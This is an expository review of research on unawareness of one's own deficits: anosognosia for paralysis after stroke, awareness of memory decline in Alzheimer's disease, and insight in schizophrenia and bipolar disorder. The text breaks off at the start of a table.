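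Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, describe patients who know that one side of the body has lost feeling but not that it has lost movement, and others who are aware of paralysis in one limb but not in the other. When patients know about paralysis in only one limb, it is usually the leg, according to Beccherle and colleagues.

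Most patients with anosognosia recognise the paralysed arm as their own but say that they can move it. In rare cases, a patient admits that the arm is paralysed but says that it isn't hers, a delusion known as *somatoparaphrenia*. A patient can therefore report correctly that an arm can't move while being wrong about whose arm it is.

### Before and after trying to move

A patient can be wrong about what she is able to do in general, or about whether she has just done it. Marcel and colleagues tested both. They asked patients to rate how well they could do tasks that need two hands, such as tying a knot, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual). If a patient's rating was too high, the researchers had her try the task and then asked again.

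Some patients did not notice that they had failed. Others noticed each failure but soon forgot it, so they remained wrong about their overall abilities even though they judged each attempt accurately. Healthy people also sometimes ignore what they notice about single answers when they rate themselves overall, but they don't usually forget within minutes that they can't use an arm.

On Bisiach's scale, these patients differ in degree. A patient who fails to clap and then realises she is paralysed scores 2, and one who says she clapped scores 3. Bottini and colleagues suggest that the two may have different problems. The first may be relying on old knowledge of what arms do and on memories from before the stroke, while the second may have lost the ability to monitor her movements as they happen.

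Marcel and colleagues also asked some of their questions from another person's viewpoint. For example, the examiner asked patients how well they could tie a knot in their present state, and how well he could tie one if he were in that state. Some patients overestimated their own ability but not the examiner's. They apparently had the information they needed but used it only when the question was about someone else.

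The researchers took this as a sign of split awareness of a single fact. That may be right, but the second question also contains a hint, because it would be odd to ask unless something were wrong with the patient's present state. A patient might use the hint when rating the examiner without applying it to herself. A useful control would be to ask the same question about an ability the patient still has. If she gave the examiner a lower rating there too, she would be responding to the hint.

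### Signs that a patient knows

Some patients deny their paralysis but act as if they knew about it. Bisiach and a colleague observed that such patients usually don't object to staying in bed. This is weak evidence by itself, since most people in hospital stay in bed when told to. Beccherle and colleagues give better examples. A patient may say she can get up and walk, but then say it would be very difficult when she is in front of a flight of stairs. Another may claim he can wash a spoon with both hands but hesitate over a butcher's knife. Other patients admit the paralysis but behave as though it didn't exist.

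Reaction times give a more controlled test. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes an experiment by Nardone and colleagues (2007), who had patients with anosognosia respond to targets while distracting words appeared. The patients responded more slowly than healthy people when the words related to paralysis, but not when they were neutral. The patients may have registered their condition without being able to report it. But they had spent days in a ward where doctors kept talking to them about paralysis, and a word can distract people because it has become familiar or unpleasant. Comparing the patients with healthy people doesn't rule this out. Stroke patients who had heard the same conversations but could move normally would be a better comparison.

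Bottini and colleagues cite two further studies of this *implicit awareness*. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2010) used a verbal task, and Moro and colleagues (2011) used movements. The two studies also found partly similar patterns of brain damage behind the mismatch between what patients said and what their responses revealed. Because the methods are so different, a quirk of one task is unlikely to explain all the results. But none of the results shows that a patient believes "I am paralysed" and is hiding that belief from herself. Some part of the brain may respond to the paralysis without giving the patient anything she could put into words.

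Vilayanur Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran (1996) told a patient that an injection would paralyse his left arm for a few minutes. The arm was already paralysed, and the syringe contained only salt water. Afterwards the patient said that the arm "seemed to want to do nothing" and wasn't moving. When they did the same with his healthy right arm, he was not fooled, so he was not just repeating what he had been told.

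The patient may have known all along and admitted it once he had a harmless excuse. But the injection also gave him a new explanation for why his arm wasn't moving, so the evidence no longer conflicted with his beliefs about himself. He may have needed a way to make sense of that evidence more than protection from bad news. We can't tell which from this single case.

### Temporary recoveries

Putting cold water in the ear canal stimulates the balance organs and briefly restores some patients' awareness of their paralysis. Simioni and colleagues describe G. B., an ambidextrous patient paralysed on the right side after a left-hemisphere lesion, whose score on Bisiach's scale of unawareness fell from 3 before the treatment to 0 after it. The improvement lasted two days. Because it began with the treatment and later wore off, natural healing is an unlikely explanation.

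An electric current can have a narrower effect. Bottini and colleagues report that Gandola and colleagues passed a weak current through one patient's scalp over the right premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements. With eyes open, the patient then judged correctly whether an attempted movement had succeeded. The denial was as strong as before when the patient tried movements with eyes closed or judged actions without trying them. The current seems to have helped the patient use vision during the attempt, without changing the general belief that the arm worked.

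Beccherle and colleagues also mention patients who became aware of their paralysis when they saw themselves on video. The video may have helped because it shows the patient as another person would see her, which would fit the patients who answered better when Marcel and colleagues asked about the examiner. It may also have helped because it shows her the arm at a time when she isn't trying to move it, which would fit the idea that trying to move produces a false impression of movement.

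The ear treatment can also bring back lost feeling in the body, so the patient may have gained new information about her arm. Such recoveries therefore don't show that she had known about her condition all along.

### Four explanations

Babinski suspected that patients lose the sensations that would let them notice the paralysis. Most people know where their arms are without looking, through a sense called *proprioception*. If a stroke destroys it, a motionless arm feels no different from a moving one. The neurologist David Levine added that patients don't directly feel the loss of sensation either. They have to discover it "by a process of self observation and inference", which is difficult for somebody who is disoriented or ignores the left side of space.

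Vocat and colleagues' results partly support this. In the first three days, loss of proprioception was the best predictor of anosognosia. A week later, neglect and disorientation were better predictors, and patients with both neglect and proprioceptive loss were more likely to be unaware than those with only one. But some patients with these losses know they are paralysed, and others are unaware of their paralysis without having these losses. Most patients with anosognosia and neglect also keep denying the weakness when an examiner moves the arm to their right side, where they can see it.

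The second explanation is that the patient's brain doesn't detect that the movement failed. Normally, when someone decides to lift her arm, her brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what the movement will feel like. It then compares the prediction with the signals that come back. If they don't match, she notices that something went wrong. Kenneth Heilman, a neurologist, proposed that patients with anosognosia no longer form the intention to move the paralysed arm, so there is no prediction to contradict. Others think that patients do form the intention and the prediction, but the comparison fails, so they experience the movement they expected.

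Heilman's version had support from a patient whose chest muscles did not contract when he tried to move his paralysed arm, although they should have contracted despite the paralysis. But another patient's muscles did respond when he imagined moving both arms. Garbarini and colleagues asked patients to draw lines with the healthy hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one. When healthy people draw both shapes at once, each hand disturbs the other and the lines become oval. The patients' lines also became oval, although the paralysed hand drew nothing. Their brains were evidently still planning the circles, which the failed-comparison version requires but Heilman's does not.

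A failed comparison can explain why a patient says that she has just clapped, but not why she still believes she can walk after several falls and after her doctor and family have told her she can't. A third group of researchers attributes this to a failure to update beliefs. In their view, the patient keeps the picture of her body that she had before the stroke, because new evidence either doesn't seem important enough to change it or doesn't stay in memory long enough. Marcel and colleagues' patients who noticed their failures and then forgot them fit this account well. But a failure to update beliefs doesn't by itself explain why the patients readily update their beliefs about other deficits, such as back pain or poor sight. Several accounts therefore combine it with lost sensation or a failed comparison, which would give the patient a false experience of the paralysed limb in particular.

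The fourth explanation, motivated denial, dominated the field for more than three decades after Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn published their studies in the 1950s. They argued that patients deny their paralysis because they can't bear it, especially if they were perfectionists before the stroke. Signs that patients implicitly know they are paralyzed fit this idea, and so does the salt-water injection.

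Most of the other evidence does not support the idea that patients deny their paralysis to protect themselves from distress. People paralysed by damage to the nerves outside the brain have just as much to deny, yet they almost never do. Vocat and colleagues found no link between anosognosia and patients' mood or optimism. In Besharati, Forkel and colleagues' *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2014), patients became more aware of their paralysis after an experimenter put them in a negative mood, for example by telling them they were doing badly at a task, but not after praise. If denial were a defence against distress, the negative mood should have strengthened it.

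Another test comes from epilepsy patients preparing for surgery. Doctors inject a drug that puts one half of the brain out of action for a few minutes and weakens the opposite side of the body. According to Simioni and colleagues, between 66% and 100% of patients were unaware of the weakness when the drug affected the right half, and between 0% and 86% when it affected the left. These patients had little reason to protect themselves from a weakness that would soon pass. Motives therefore don't seem to start the denial, though they may still affect what a stroke patient says about her paralysis.

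### Where the damage is

In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) looked for the brain damage that distinguishes patients who deny their paralysis from those who don't. They compared 95 patients who had scored 2 or 3 on Bisiach's scale with 79 who had scored 0. All had right-hemisphere strokes and a severely weak or paralysed left arm. The researchers mapped each patient's damage from brain scans and calculated which long-distance connections it had probably cut.

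Anosognosia was associated with disconnection in the premotor loop, which helps plan and monitor movements; the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, memory and thinking about oneself; and the ventral attention network, which helps people notice important things they weren't looking for. Adding any one of the four main tracts to a statistical model based on the patients' age, symptoms and other background facts made the data at least 180 times as likely. The best model tested included all four tracts and direct damage to three brain areas, including the insula.

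These findings count against any explanation that relies on failed comparison alone, since only the premotor loop has much to do with monitoring movement. They fit an account in which a patient fails to notice that her arm hasn't moved and then fails to update her beliefs about herself. Motivated denial alone also doesn't easily explain them, because the 79 aware patients had much the same reason to deny their paralysis.

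Pacella and colleagues adjusted for neglect, memory and the severity of the paralysis, but not for loss of proprioception, which had been Vocat and colleagues' best predictor in the first days. Some of the apparent effect of a disconnected network could therefore come from lost sensation that accompanies the same damage. The link between each network and a mental process also comes from other research, since a scan can show that a tract is probably cut but not that the patient has stopped updating her beliefs.

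The results describe a difference between groups, so not every unaware patient need have damage to all three networks. Marcel and colleagues had already found that no single factor or combination accounted for all their patients. The stage of recovery also matters. Vocat and colleagues linked anosognosia in the first three days mainly to damage in the insula and nearby structures. They linked anosognosia that persisted after a week to additional damage, including in the premotor cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Pacella and colleagues tested their unaware patients about five weeks after the stroke on average, when many people have already regained awareness, so their findings may be better evidence about why denial lasts than about why it begins.

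Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, also concluded that several networks are involved. They used a different method, working from pictures of the brain damage of 28 patients in 21 earlier publications. The agreement is useful, but 20 of those publications described single cases, and doctors tend to write up unusual patients. The damage is also hard to trace exactly from small published pictures.

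### Denial in people without brain damage

People with heart disease or cancer sometimes deny that they are ill, and healthy people tend to be optimistic about themselves, so some psychologists have seen anosognosia as an extreme form of an ordinary tendency. Langer and Bogousslavsky review evidence that denial can protect heart patients from distress during early recovery and harm them later. Anosognosia may sound like this kind of denial but have a different cause. A man who says that his heart attack was nothing much usually knows that he had one and is judging how serious it was, whereas a patient with anosognosia is wrong about a fact that she could check by trying to lift her arm.

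Anosognosia proves that a person can be sincere and confident, and sensible about nearly everything else, yet wrong about something obvious. A listener therefore can't infer from someone's lucidity and certainty that she knows whether she can move. But, as with the split-brain patient P.S., this doesn't show how often people with intact brains make such errors.

The mechanisms don't transfer easily to healthy people either. If anosognosia requires lost sensation, a failed comparison or cut connections, people without that damage can still discover mistakes about their own abilities. A healthy woman who wrongly believes that she can lift a heavy box will find out when she tries.

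## Awareness of memory loss in Alzheimer's disease

To find out that her memory is failing, a person has to notice that she has forgotten something and then remember having noticed. People with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, often forget that they noticed, and sometimes they don't notice at all.

In the preclinical stage of Alzheimer's disease, the proteins amyloid and tau build up in the brain while the person still does normally on memory tests. In the next stage, *mild cognitive impairment*, tests show a deficit but the person still manages daily life alone. In the final stage, dementia, the person can no longer do so. Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, cite an estimate that these stages last about 10, 4 and 6 years for someone in the preclinical stage at 70. Mild cognitive impairment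 also has other causes, such as depression, and some people with it recover.

### Three measures that often disagree

Researchers measure awareness of memory loss in three ways. In *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018) used all three on the same 27 patients, 15 with mild cognitive impairment and 12 with Alzheimer's dementia.

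- A clinician interviewed the patient and the caregiver separately, then rated the patient's insight from 0 (full) to 2 (none) on four points, such as why she had come and whether her problems were getting worse. A total of 2 or more counted as anosognosia.
- The patient and the caregiver answered the same 30 questions about the patient's difficulties, and the researchers subtracted her answers from the caregiver's.
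- The patient took five tests and rated her performance on each from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The researchers subtracted her actual score, converted to the same scale.

The clinician's rating and the questionnaire correlated at 0.61, perhaps partly because the caregiver contributed to both. The test-based scores agreed much less well with these two measures, with nine of the ten correlations between 0.16 and 0.42. The tenth was 0.59, but it disappears if we hold the patients' scores on that test constant, so it probably reflects ability more than awareness.

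Correlations this low mean that the methods often classify the same person differently. If each method labels the less aware half of the patients "unaware" and the scores follow bell curves, two methods that correlate at 0.61 will classify about 29% of the patients differently, and two that correlate at 0.3 will classify about 40% differently.

An imaginary patient tells her doctor that she has come because of her memory, which counts as insight. Her husband reports twice as many lapses as she does, so she counts as unaware on the questionnaire. She then recalls three words out of ten and guesses that she recalled three, so she counts as aware on the test. All three results could be right, because she can know that she has a problem and judge what she did a moment ago without knowing how big the problem is.

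These disagreements partly explain why estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's disease have anosognosia range from 20% to 80%, according to Hallam, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* Cacciamani and colleagues give a range of 40% to 91% for the dementia stage and attribute the variation mainly to the severity of the dementia. But they also note that the three studies with the lowest figures all used the 30-question questionnaire, while an interview that also covered patients' social and emotional lives gave a higher figure. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* points out that precise estimates for each method and stage don't exist, so we can't say how much each factor contributes.

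The wording of a question may matter just as much. Moore, Lund and Russell (2026), in *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, reviewed two studies that each classified patients by a single question. When researchers asked "Do you feel like your memory has become worse?", 4.6% of patients said no. When others asked "Do you feel you have more problems with your memory than most?", 58.2% said no. The studies had different patients, but the wording could also have contributed to the gap. A woman of 75 whose friends are also getting forgetful could truthfully say yes to the first question and no to the second.

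### From complaint to unawareness

Cacciamani and colleagues combined the results of 18 studies that included people with mild cognitive impairment. The table gives the differences in average awareness in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. "Amnestic" means that the impairment affects memory.

| Comparison | Number of studies | Difference in awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Amnestic mild cognitive impairment and healthy people | 10 | −0.56 (−0.88 to −0.25) |
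| Mild Alzheimer's dementia and amnestic mild cognitive impairment | 14 | −0.75 (−1.02 to −0.48) |
| Mild Alzheimer's dementia and healthy people | 6 | −1.39 (−1.92 to −0.85) |

If awareness follows a bell curve in each group, about 29% of people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment and about 8% of people with mild dementia would be more aware than the average healthy person. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would produce, which isn't surprising given how poorly the measures agree. The studies may also have missed some of the least aware people, because doctors usually look for a complaint about memory before they diagnose mild cognitive impairment.

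In two long-term studies in the same review, patients' ratings of their own difficulties stayed about the same while their informants' ratings rose. The gap grew because the patients' memories got worse and their self-reports didn't change to match.

Before any impairment, people often rate their memory below their test scores. Some complain about it while they still score normally and their families have noticed nothing. Researchers call this *hypernosognosia*, or heightened awareness. Measured against the test, it is a negative introspective bias, but the person may still be right. Doctors compare the person's score with those of others of similar age and education, while the person compares their memory with what it used to be. Someone whose memory has declined from excellent to average will score normally, even though their complaint is accurate.

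Most such memory complaints are not caused by early Alzheimer's disease, though. Anxiety, depression and ordinary ageing also cause them, and most people who report them never develop mild cognitive impairment.

López-Martos, Suárez-Calvet and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness of episodic memory and meta-cognitive profiles*, tested whether heightened awareness is associated with the disease itself. They gave a memory test to 314 unimpaired people, aged 61 on average, and asked them to rate their performance from 0 to 100. They estimated the amount of amyloid in the brain from spinal fluid. The more amyloid people had, the more they underrated their performance, up to the level that counts as abnormal. Above that level, the trend reversed.

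The effect was very small. People with normal protein levels scored 66.7 on average and rated themselves at 66.1, while the 23 people with abnormal levels of both amyloid and tau scored 59.9 and rated themselves at 62.9. Individual errors varied by about 11 points, so a self-rating would be almost useless for telling who has the disease. The researchers tested each person only once, so the curve could mean that people go from underrating themselves to overrating themselves, or that different people make different errors, as López-Martos and colleagues suggest.

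Cacciamani and colleagues summarise a few studies that have tried to date the loss of awareness. Hanseeuw and colleagues (2020) found that unimpaired people reported more memory problems than their informants did until about 1.6 years before developing mild cognitive impairment. In people who already had mild cognitive impairment, unawareness appeared 3.2 years before dementia. Wilson and colleagues compared answers to two questions about memory with test scores in 239 people who developed dementia, and found no loss of awareness until 2.6 years before the dementia began.

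Another study avoided the problem of not knowing who will fall ill by including 396 people in Colombia who carry a rare mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease early in life. On average, they complained of more memory problems than their informants reported until about age 35, and were unaware of their decline by about 43, about six years before dementia typically starts.

People who complain about their memory can also be unaware of how much it has declined. In a study of older people who all complained about their memory, of the 19 who reported fewer difficulties than their informants did, 47% had abnormal amyloid, compared with 24% of the 86 who reported more. How much people complained was not by itself related to any marker of the disease. However, another study, of 106 people at a memory clinic, linked amyloid to heightened awareness, so the evidence from people without impairment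 is still mixed.

### Who notices first?

If people notice their own decline before anyone else does, their reports should be a better early warning than other people's. Several studies have tested this by giving the same questionnaire to participants and to *study partners*, the relatives or friends who report on them.

One such questionnaire is the Cognitive Function Instrument. *Study partner types and prediction of cognitive performance* analysed answers from 450 older people, concentrating on those with the lowest scores at the start. Participants' own answers predicted their later performance better than their study partners' answers did. But as the study went on, spouses' answers became increasingly accurate, relative to participants' own, about performance at the same visit. *Participant and study partner prediction and identification of cognitive impairment*, which used a different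 questionnaire, found in its main comparison that participants and partners predicted later performance equally well at first. By 48 months, the partners' reports were more informative about current performance.

The biological evidence is similar. In *Item-Level Investigation of Participant and Study Partner Report*, abnormal amyloid in unimpaired people was associated with more complaints on seven of the 15 questions in both the participant and partner versions of the Cognitive Function Instrument, and the association was slightly stronger for participants' own answers. *Differential Patterns of Domain-Specific Cognitive Complaints and Awareness* found that partners' reports best distinguished the stages of the disease but did not distinguish unimpaired people with amyloid from those without it. So people may notice a change slightly before their partners do, but any advantage seems small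 and doesn't last.

A recent study seems to support a larger advantage. In *The Role of Dyads in Subjective Reporting and Prediction of Cognitive Worsening*, Pérez-Blanco, Nieto-Vieites and colleagues (2025) followed 175 people from the CompAS cohort in north-western Spain for between 17 and 76 months. None had measurable impairment at first, but all reported at least some forgetfulness. The study reports that participants whose informants had noticed little were 65% more likely, at any given time, to get worse than those whose informants agreed with them.

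There seems to be a mistake in the analysis. Only 40 of the 175 people developed mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The statistical method normally treats the other 135 as "censored", meaning they had not got worse when the researchers last saw them, but the paper reports that nobody was censored. The reported standard error of 0.16 is also about what 175 cases would produce, whereas 40 would produce about 0.3. If the analysis counted everyone as having got worse, the 65% mostly reflects how long the two groups were in the study. The study also could not test whether informants sometimes notice first, because only two of the people who did not complain themselves had an informant who did.

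### Unawareness as a warning sign

Unawareness might help predict whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia. Of the 11 studies that Moore and colleagues reviewed, six found a statistically significant link, one found none, and four either fell short of significance or didn't test for it. Every study measured awareness differently. The reviewers add that better studies were more likely to find a link, but this rests on three of the five high-quality studies finding one, compared with three of the other six.

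It is also unclear whether these studies show that unawareness itself matters. Most measured unawareness partly by an informant's report, and an informant who reports many problems may simply be describing a more severe illness. In the largest study, the odds of developing dementia were about twice as high when only the informant complained as when nobody did. Patients in neither group complained, so the groups differ in what the informant said. It would be fairer to compare patients who complain with patients who don't, among those whose informants complain equally.

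Another study in the review allows something close to this, and its result fits poorly with the idea that unaware patients are at greater risk. Risk was highest when both the patient and the informant had complaints, at about five times that of the comparison group. It was a little over twice that of the comparison group when informants had many complaints but patients had few. However, 83% of patients who reported no problems developed dementia, compared with 44% of those who reported many, so the study doesn't settle whether unawareness goes with higher risk.

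Hanseeuw and colleagues provide better evidence that low awareness matters. They found that low awareness predicted decline even among people with equal amyloid levels and memory scores. But an informant may notice memory lapses at home that a test misses, so this result could still partly reflect how ill the patients were.

### The Cognitive Awareness Model

The most influential explanation of unawareness in Alzheimer's disease is the Cognitive Awareness Model, which Agnew and Robin Morris proposed in 1998 and which Morris and Daniel Mograbi later revised. Suppose a woman can't remember a neighbour's name. According to the model, information about this failure goes to a *comparator*, part of the system that directs attention and monitors what a person is doing. The comparator checks it against a *personal database*, a store of beliefs about herself that includes "I'm good with names". If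 the two don't match, the comparator signals to a *metacognitive awareness system*, and she becomes conscious of the failure. Her database should then change to "I've started forgetting names", which requires her to form a lasting memory.

Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, distinguish three kinds of anosognosia by where this process breaks down. In *executive anosognosia*, the comparator misses the mismatch. In *mnemonic anosognosia*, which they consider the main kind in Alzheimer's disease, the woman may notice the failure but her database doesn't change. In *primary anosognosia*, the awareness system itself is damaged or cut off from the rest. The first two predict different reports:

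| What fails | Just after she forgets the name | The next day |
|---|---|---|
| The comparator | "That went fine" | "My memory is good" |
| Updating the database | "I couldn't remember it" | "My memory is good" |

A doctor who only asks how her memory is will hear the same answer in both cases. The model also allows for failures that affect a patient's behaviour without her being aware of them. For example, she might start writing everything down while still saying that her memory is good.

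In 2009 Mograbi, Morris and a colleague used the term *petrified self* for a self-image based on old memories that new experience no longer updates. People with Alzheimer's disease usually remember the distant past better than recent events, and general facts about themselves ("I was a bookkeeper") often outlast memories of particular events. A patient may therefore judge her memory by what it was like years ago.

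Lenzoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients with Alzheimer's disease estimated their performance on a memory test more accurately after taking it than before. An hour later, their estimates were as inaccurate as they had been before the test. In another study, training improved patients' memory and some of their judgements about it, but they still overestimated how well they would do.

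"Petrified" is too strong if taken literally. Lenzoni and colleagues point out that people with mild dementia can still tell a coherent story of their lives, and worry more than healthy people about whether they are still the same person. A patient's self-image may also include mild forgetfulness by the time it stops changing, if she noticed her first lapses while she could still form new memories. That would explain why patients in the long-term studies kept reporting about the same level of difficulty while they got worse.

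Brain scans don't show which failure matters most. Hallam and colleagues found that unawareness was most often linked to two areas in the frontal lobes, which the comparator is thought to depend on, and to the medial temporal lobe, which forms new memories. Many patients probably have both failures, so *executive anosognosia* and *mnemonic anosognosia* may work better as names for the failures than for separate groups of patients.

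### Predicting a whole list and judging a single word

The model predicts that patients will do worst when they must rely on stored beliefs about themselves, and better when they can judge something they have just done. *Metamemory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease* (Brandt, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reviews 21 studies relevant to this prediction.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell patients that they will see a list of ten words and ask them to predict how many they will recall. Patients usually predict too many. In one study, patients and healthy people predicted that they would recall the same number of words, but the healthy people recalled more than they had predicted and the patients recalled fewer. The patients' predictions were therefore typical for people of their age but no longer accurate for them.

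Experience of the task often helps patients judge their memory. In one experiment by Moulin and colleagues, patients lowered their predictions of their recall after seeing the list. In another study, 20 patients overestimated their recall beforehand, but after the test their revised predictions were as accurate as healthy people's. But when Galeone and colleagues gave patients three lists in a row without telling them their scores, the patients overestimated their recall each time, while healthy people's predictions became almost perfect by the third list.

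Patients can be surprisingly good at judging their memory for single words. Moulin and colleagues asked them to rate how likely they were to recall each word, and their ratings distinguished easy words from hard ones as well as healthy people's did. But this may show only that they knew which words were hard. In a stronger test, 16 patients picked out words they had seen before and rated their confidence in each choice. They made more errors than healthy people, but their confidence predicted which choices were right just as well.

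Other judgements about single items are much less reliable. Patients who fail to recall an answer tend to be overconfident that they would recognise it. In a study of 49 patients, those whom clinicians had classed as unaware were more confident than the others about answers they later got wrong, but not about those they got right. Lenzoni and colleagues also cite two studies that found the opposite of the usual pattern, with patients judging single items poorly but predicting their overall performance fairly well. Some of these failures may come from the memory loss itself, because patients who remember little are mostly guessing.

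The accuracy of a patient's self-report seems to depend more on whether she has the evidence in front of her than on how broad the question is. A doctor should therefore ask "How many of those words did you get?" straight after the test, rather than "How is your memory?" If the patient correctly answers three, she can still monitor her memory in the moment, whatever she says about it in general.

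That answer doesn't show that she can make safe daily decisions. In one of the studies that Brandt and colleagues reviewed, patients who were unaware of their memory loss were worse at deciding how to manage their medication. Someone who has just judged her test performance correctly may forget the result within an hour and refuse a pill organiser because she believes she has never needed one. To find out whether she takes her pills, the doctor would do better to ask a relative or count the pills left in the box.

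## Insight in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression

Psychiatrists say that a man lacks *insight* when he says that his neighbours are putting thoughts into his head and that there is nothing wrong with him. A doctor can check a forgetful patient's account by counting her pills, but it is harder to know what to check this man's account against.

Schizophrenia often causes psychosis, which means hallucinations, such as voices nobody else can hear, and delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite strong evidence against them. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of unusual energy with elation or irritability, and some also have psychotic symptoms. *Anosognosia in schizophrenia* (Rose and Harvey, 2024) cites estimates that between 50% and 98% of people with schizophrenia are unaware that they have a mental illness. The range is probably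 so wide partly because researchers have used "insight" to mean several different things.

### Three kinds of insight

*Clinical insight* is awareness of one's own mental illness. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David divided it into three overlapping parts: recognising that one has a mental illness, recognising unusual experiences as symptoms of it, and going along with treatment. A person can have one part without the others. For example, a woman may take her tablets every day because her mother insists, but still believe that the voices she hears come from a transmitter.

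Xavier Amador and his colleagues published the Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder (SUMD) in 1993. An interviewer rates how aware the patient is of having a disorder, of what medication does for her and of how the illness has affected her life. For each symptom, the interviewer also rates whether she knows she has it and whether she attributes it to illness. A man who says he hears the voices of angels is aware of the symptom but attributes it to something else.

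*Cognitive insight* is the willingness to question one's own beliefs and accept correction. In the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, published in 2004, people rate how much they agree with 15 statements about themselves. Nine measure self-reflectiveness, such as admitting that one has jumped to conclusions. The other six measure self-certainty, such as being sure that one's own interpretations are right. The score is the self-reflectiveness total minus the self-certainty total.

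This scale is itself a self-report, so it is open to the circularity problem. For example, a man who never doubts himself may sincerely describe himself as open-minded. The self-certainty statements are less vulnerable, because someone who agrees that his interpretations are definitely right is showing certainty by agreeing. Comparing patients' scores with healthy people's may also be misleading. *Neuropsychological and psychopathological variables modulating cognitive insight in people with schizophrenia* mentions researchers who see no evidence that the concept applies to people both with and without psychosis.

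*Neurocognitive insight* is awareness of one's own problems with memory, attention and other cognitive abilities. It is the easiest of the three to check, because researchers can compare what patients say with their test scores.

Patients often have insight into symptoms such as hearing voices but not into cognitive deficits such as poor memory. Tercero, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Meta-cognitive Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure introspective accuracy*, cite a study in which 70% of people with schizophrenia had full insight into their symptoms, but only 27% were aware of their cognitive deficits.

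Correlations between patients' ratings of their cognitive problems and their test scores are often close to zero. *The Discrepancy between Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Cognitive and Functional Ability* (Harris, Blanco and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies of people with schizophrenia and related disorders. In one, scores on a questionnaire about awareness of cognitive problems had a correlation of 0.06 with scores on a set of cognitive tests. All 71 patients in that study had measurable impairments, which left less room for a correlation. But in a Tunisian study of 104 patients, the correlations between complaints and individual test scores were no larger than 0.12.

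The kinds of insight partly overlap. In Beck's original sample, people with higher cognitive insight were also more aware of having a disorder. Harris and colleagues describe a study that divided 51 patients by clinical insight. Reports of everyday mental slips correlated with memory and general ability at 0.37 to 0.48 among the 24 patients with good insight, but no correlation was statistically significant among the 27 with poor insight. The difference between the groups may be smaller than this suggests, because with 27 people a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant. *Cognitive insight and introspective accuracy in individuals with bipolar disorder* (Wels, Dalkner and colleagues, 2023) also cites a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder that found no correlation between Beck's scale of cognitive insight and measures of clinical insight.

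### Accurate, too high or too low

Harris and colleagues found weak to modest agreement overall between patients' self-ratings and outside measures. Several of the studies also sorted patients by the direction of their errors:

| Study | Outside measure | Accurate | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowie and colleagues | Informants' ratings of everyday functioning | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Okada | Informants' ratings of social functioning | 41% | 31% | 28% |
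| Olsson and colleagues | Test of everyday skills | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Cognitive tests | 12% | 49% | 39% |

These percentages don't show what share of people with schizophrenia know themselves well, because each study used its own cutoff for accuracy. A fifth study of the same kind reported that about five-sixths of patients agreed with their informants. But it counted them as agreeing if the differences between their ratings fell within limits that normally enclose about 95% of the differences in each area of life. With three or four areas, about five-sixths of people would fall inside all the limits however large the differences were.

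In Olsson and colleagues' study, which has the best-looking figures in the table, 70% of patients did badly on the test of everyday skills. With only two categories, those patients couldn't underestimate themselves. A fifth of the patients who did well rated themselves too low, and just over half of those who did badly rated themselves too high. Self-ratings matched the test for 56% of patients, only modestly better than the 45% expected by chance if the two were unrelated.

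By the same figures, these patients' admissions of difficulty are more informative than their denials, as with memory loss. Those who said they had difficulties were right 84% of the time (32 out of every 38), whereas those who said they managed well were right 39% of the time (24 out of every 62).

Large errors can also cancel out across patients. Harvey and colleagues (2019), in a study that Harris and colleagues review, compared patients' ratings of their own everyday functioning with ratings by informants or researchers. Patients were often wrong, but they overrated and underrated themselves about equally, so a clinician who lowered every self-rating would make many ratings less accurate.

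Patients rated themselves more accurately on concrete skills, such as washing and dressing, than on how well they got on with people. They were also more accurate about work skills if they had a job at the time. Zell and Krizan found that healthy people's self-ratings were also more accurate for specific and familiar tasks. Some of what looks like a symptom may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of judging something one hasn't done lately.

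People with bipolar disorder seem to judge their test performance better than people with schizophrenia do. In *Immediate post performance judgements about cognitive performance in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, Dalkner and colleagues (2023) gave a short set of cognitive tests to 122 people with schizophrenia and 113 with bipolar disorder, who estimated their performance after each test. Both groups overestimated their performance, but estimates and scores shared 30% of their variance in bipolar disorder and only 5% in schizophrenia (correlations of about 0.55 and 0.22). If estimates and scores follow bell curves, about 68% of the people with bipolar disorder who scored above their group's median would also have given an estimate above their group's median estimate, compared with 57% of those with schizophrenia and 50% by chance.

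### Sixty-four cards

Patients may misjudge themselves because they never had good evidence about their performance, or because they had it and ignored it. A low correlation is consistent with either explanation. Tercero and colleagues tested the two explanations by telling people after every answer whether they were right.

They used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, whose cards show figures that differ in colour, number and shape. A participant matches each card to one of four others. Nobody tells her which feature to match by, so she has to work out the rule from hearing "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning.

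In Tercero and colleagues' version, 99 people with schizophrenia and 67 with bipolar disorder each sorted 64 cards. After each card, participants said whether they had sorted it correctly and rated their confidence in that judgement from 1 to 5 before hearing the answer. At the end, they rated their whole performance from 1 to 100, where 50 meant about as good as a typical person.

| | Schizophrenia | Bipolar disorder |
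|---|---|---|
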